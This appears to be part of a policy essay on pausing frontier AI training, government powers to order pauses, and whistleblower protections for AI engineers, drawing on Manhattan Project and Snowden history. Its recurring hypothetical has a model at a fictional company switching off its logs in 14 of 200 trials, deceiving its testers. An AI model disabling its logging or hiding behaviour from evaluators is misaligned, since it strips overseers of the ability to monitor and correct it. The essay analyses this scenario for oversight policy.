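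Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of the plan. It delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. A company that waited three months while its rivals didn't could fall behind them, so the gap is some evidence for Amodei's view that voluntary restraint isn't enough.

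*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's call for regulation met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. However, it considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

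### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose that on 3 March the engineer at Corvane sends officials in all three capitals her evidence that the half-trained model switched off its logs in 14 of 200 trials. Her evidence contradicts the company's public statement.

The EU's AI Office could ask for the test records if Corvane already sells models there, though Corvane might argue that the unfinished model is exempt. The scientific panel could also send an alert. The Commission could prepare to keep the model out of Europe, but it would have no clear power to stop the run.

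California's attorney general could subpoena the records, because Corvane's public statement may have broken SB 53's ban on materially false claims about catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services could only wait for a report. Only a judge could order the training run stopped, and the attorney general would have to explain why a false statement justified that order.

In Washington, the FTC could demand the same records on the grounds that Corvane had deceived the public, and a congressional committee could issue a subpoena if its majority agreed. Nobody clearly has the power to order Corvane to stop, so officials would probably call the chief executive and ask for a pause, as they did over the cryptography research. Corvane might well agree, especially if it had government contracts to lose.

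The 2026 bills would produce different results. Lieu and Moran's bill probably wouldn't apply, because the model is unreleased and misbehaved in a structured test. The FRONTIER Act could allow an order if the commerce secretary thought a catastrophe was imminent, but 14 bad trials might not prove that. Amodei's plan would allow an order on a lower standard.

Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, Corvane's duty to report the deception would depend on how the trials worked, because neither law counts deception as an incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exemption is reasonable because companies might stop looking for deception if every discovery led to penalties. But the first evidence of deception is likely to appear in such tests. It would be better to require companies to report the results and protect them from penalties for running the test. Meanwhile, the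 engineer should tell officials whether the model ever switched off its logs outside tests designed to make it do so.

### Whether officials should have a standing power

The best argument for a standing power is that a warning would reach someone who could act on it. The nuclear regulator could close Peach Bottom a week after receiving a tip because it didn't need a new law. In September 2026, senators who took the AI warnings seriously first had to agree on what power the government should have, and they ran out of time. Discussing Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

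A power to order short pauses would also let officials act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a resignation raised the probability of danger to 14%, and stopping a model was justified only above 25%. If a two-week pause did a tenth as much harm as stopping the model for good, the threshold would fall to about 3%. The resignation would then justify a pause, as long as two weeks gave officials a good chance of finding the danger.

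In the same example, 95 of the 110 resignations concerned safe models, so officials who paused a run after each one would be wrong about six times out of seven. A disgruntled employee could delay a product, perhaps with a rival's encouragement. Companies might respond by letting fewer staff see test results. Some employees might keep quiet about a modest concern if reporting it could halt their colleagues' work.

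Political misuse is the more serious danger. A president who wanted to punish one developer or help another could use a warning as a pretext. This is plausible, since Anthropic has already accused the government of using existing powers to retaliate against it. But refusing to create a formal power wouldn't remove the informal ones. If VandeHei is right that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models, it did so without publishing its reasons, so the public can't judge them.

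A formal power to stop a training run could be much safer if each order expired automatically after a couple of weeks, unless officials repeated the alarming test and persuaded a judge to extend the order. In the Corvane case, an order issued on 4 March would lapse on 18 March, which should leave enough time to rerun 200 trials. Lieu and Moran's bill provides for a report to Congress and a court challenge, but sets no expiry date for a shutdown.

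## Whistleblowing if frontier AI becomes a secret state project

A power to stop a training run works best when the officials who hold it aren't running the project. If the US government trained frontier models itself and classified the work, the president would be in charge of both the project and the decision whether to halt it. An employee who took her concerns to a newspaper could go to prison, and few people would have the security clearance to hear those concerns.

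### Why publication could be a crime

An employee who publishes a private company's test results risks being fired and sued, but if the results came from a secret government project, she could face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. The act protects information about national defence whether or not it is marked as classified, according to Mulligan and Elsea's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023). They found that no defendant has ever been acquitted by arguing that the public interest justified a leak.

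Jurors may not hear the argument that a disclosure served the public interest. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that courts had normally excluded it from leak trials since the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) proposes a narrow defence for people who responsibly disclose government wrongdoing. An AI engineer who disclosed a dangerous model might still not qualify, because a project can produce one without any official doing wrong.

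She could still resign in public, as Coxon did. But she couldn't describe the danger, and the government would probably insist on reviewing anything she wrote about her work before she published it.

### The official route

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of the 18 US intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to Congress through their agency's inspector general. The U.S. Code also lets former employees and contractors report what happened while they worked there. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), an urgent concern can be a serious problem in an intelligence activity, but not "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

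If Corvane were a secret government laboratory, the engineer whose model switched off its logs in 14 of 200 trials could reasonably call that a serious problem, while a colleague who thought the whole AI race was reckless would be disagreeing with a policy. Neither could use the 1998 act if the laboratory belonged to an office outside the intelligence agencies.

Despite its name, the act didn't forbid reprisals. President Obama forbade them in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012). The directive also covers employees elsewhere in government who are eligible to see classified information. Like the general federal act, it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even when the danger breaks no law. But it doesn't authorise anyone to give secrets to the press, as Aftergood (2012)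 points out in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*.

Enforcement is weak. If an inspector general finds that an agency punished someone for making a report, the head of the agency has to consider the recommended remedy but can reject it. An outside panel can review the case for up to 180 days, and the agency can reject its advice too. Someone who works on a classified model needs a security clearance to do her job, but according to DeVine, when Congress wrote the protections into law in 2014, it gave employees no right to sue over losing one.

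A national AI project would probably hire many of its engineers through existing companies, so whistleblower protection for contractors is important. Contractors waited longest for it. In 2013 the watchdog group POGO complained that the government still hadn't said whether PPD-19 covered them, and Congress didn't protect them from retaliation until January 2018.

### One complaint's path to Congress

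On paper, a credible complaint reaches Congress within three weeks.

| Step | Time allowed | How it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector general judges whether the complaint is credible | 14 days | The inspector general rejects it |
| The agency head sends a credible complaint to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The agency head withholds it |
| If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the employee goes to the committees herself | None | She needs security guidance from the agency head first |
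| Members of Congress ask for the evidence | None | The administration claims executive privilege |

In May 2025 someone filed a classified complaint accusing Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, and another agency of misconduct. The acting inspector general found the allegations against Gabbard not credible and couldn't reach a conclusion about the other agency, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for whistleblowers. The complainant could still go to Congress, but only after receiving security guidance from Gabbard.

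The complaint then stayed in a safe for more than eight months. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence on 2 February 2026, and Gabbard's office provided guidance for sending it to Congress the same day, The Daily Beast reported. Eight senior members of Congress could then read a heavily redacted version. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege. Senator Mark Warner's office wrote in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026) that by 24 February the complainant still had no guidance on how to meet the committees.

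Gabbard denied hiding anything. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* that the inspector general had to lock up the complaint because the complainant had included highly sensitive intelligence. That explains the safe but not the missing guidance, which she blamed on a lawyer who hadn't told her it was due. The complaint may well have been wrong, but the committees couldn't find out, and they seem to have received it only because of a press report.

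A complaint can also stall after an inspector general accepts it. In August 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers said the law requiring such complaints to reach Congress within seven days didn't apply, because the president isn't a member of the intelligence community. Congress received the complaint 30 days after the inspector general's letter. A president who ordered a secret laboratory to continue a dangerous training run could raise the same objection.

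In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide which whistleblower complaints count as urgent. But inspectors general can be fired, and Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) attacks the 2019 inspector general for relying on second-hand evidence. An employee of a secret AI project may have only second-hand evidence, because such projects divide the work so that few people see much of it.

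If the Corvane engineer reported on 3 March and everyone met the deadlines, Congress would hear by 24 March. At the pace of the 2019 complaint, it would hear in mid-April, and at the pace of the 2025 complaint, in November, more than four months after the training run had finished.

### The scientists of 1945

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how hard it is to warn a government about one of its own secret projects. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman was investigating military spending when he came across a huge, unexplained plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

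That June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. They predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Officials did consider the proposal briefly, but within days four senior scientists advising the government replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

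A petition by Leo Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, received less consideration. Dated 17 July and signed by 70 scientists, it asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, held on to it until 1 August. There is no evidence that Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it.

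The scientists had more influence once they could speak openly. From autumn 1945, many of them lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian commission in 1946. Others also wanted one, but members of Congress could now hear from the scientists directly.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had already left. He had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and he resigned at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why and published a full account only in 1985. His departure had no visible effect on the project, because hardly anyone knew it was a protest.

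### Snowden and the 2015 reform

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, went outside official channels and had much more effect. In June 2013 he gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The records now stay with the phone companies, and the government needs a court's approval to search them.

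Snowden's disclosure was a trigger for the reform, since most people hadn't known the programme existed. But the reform also came when it did partly because the law used to justify the programme was about to expire and an appeals court had just ruled that the law didn't permit it. Much of the other surveillance that Snowden revealed continued.

Some members of Congress had known about the phone records all along. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but he couldn't legally explain what he meant. The programme continued even though overseers in Congress with clearance strongly objected to it.

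Snowden claimed that the official channels offered no protection to a contractor. DeVine supports him on reprisals, although contractors could already submit complaints under the 1998 procedure. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces charges under the Espionage Act. He also took many documents unrelated to Americans' privacy, so he is a poor model for someone who wants to reveal only one dangerous test result.

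### Rotblat's societal verification

Rotblat later proposed using insiders to detect secret weapons programmes, an approach he called *societal verification*. Countries that signed a disarmament treaty would give their citizens both the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. These reports would supplement inspections and satellites, because warheads are small enough to hide. Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers* says that a draft treaty, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, would protect people who reported violations and give them a right of asylum.

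One objection is that a government planning to cheat would also punish anyone who reported it. Israeli agents abducted the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu in 1986 after he described Israel's weapons programme to a British newspaper, and he spent 18 years in prison. Asylum might have helped him if he had reached it in time. His evidence didn't show a breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel hadn't joined it.

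Societal verification might suit an agreement between states to pause frontier training. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or running an old one. An employee might know. She would be reporting a clear breach, such as a training run above an agreed size, so she wouldn't have to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous. A rival state could plant false reports, so a report should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

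The chance of a report depends on how many people understand what they are seeing. If *n* people know of a breach and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% if 200 people know but only 18% if 20 do. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. A government could likewise divide up the work on an AI project so that most workers didn't know its purpose, and it might need far fewer people as AI took over more of the research.

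Whistleblowing would be much less useful without a treaty. An employee of a secret American project would have no treaty breach to report and no international authority to report to, and her own government could treat the report as espionage.

### How close the United States is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

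*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) supports public ownership, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both central control and public ownership, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A state laboratory could publish its safety results, but one meant to beat China would probably keep them secret.

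In early December 2026 private companies were still training the leading models, but the government had begun to classify its testing of them. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

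The order doesn't require any developer to hand over an unreleased model, so Breaking Defense's (2026) report that companies can't opt out of the NSA's part seems too strong. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The order allows safeguards against "insider risk", but it doesn't require a report to Congress and has no provision for an employee who wants to report a danger.

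The White House would not disclose who had seen its unpublished August framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. In September, the government answered Protect Democracy's lawsuit with 132 pages of records, but they revealed little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

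Frontier AI is still a long way from being a secret state project. An engineer at an AI company can describe her own test results without breaking secrecy laws, as long as they don't contain national defence information. But if the NSA told her that her model had failed a classified test, she might commit a crime by disclosing the result.

### Secrecy and cleared oversight

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the information itself is dangerous. Examples include the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 and a model's weights, which a rival could steal instead of training its own model. Szilard himself saw the value of secrecy. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer.

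But officials can also classify information that the public badly needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the rules allow this even when the benefits of disclosure plainly outweigh the harm. Szilard's petition, for example, made an argument about when to use the bomb and contained no instructions for building one.

Overseers with security clearance could examine the dangerous details without publishing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and judges which ones meet it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, so they would be better placed to judge a company's model than a secret Pentagon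 model.

Trustworthy official channels could also protect secrets. DeVine notes that employees are arguably more likely to use those channels if they expect to be safe, and more likely to leak if they don't. An employee on a secret AI project would need a way to reach Congress without permission from the people running the project. Congress could also give the overseers power to pause a training run while they checked the employee's evidence, so they wouldn't be left in Wyden's position. The overseers could publish how many warnings they received and how many runs they paused without revealing anything about the models.
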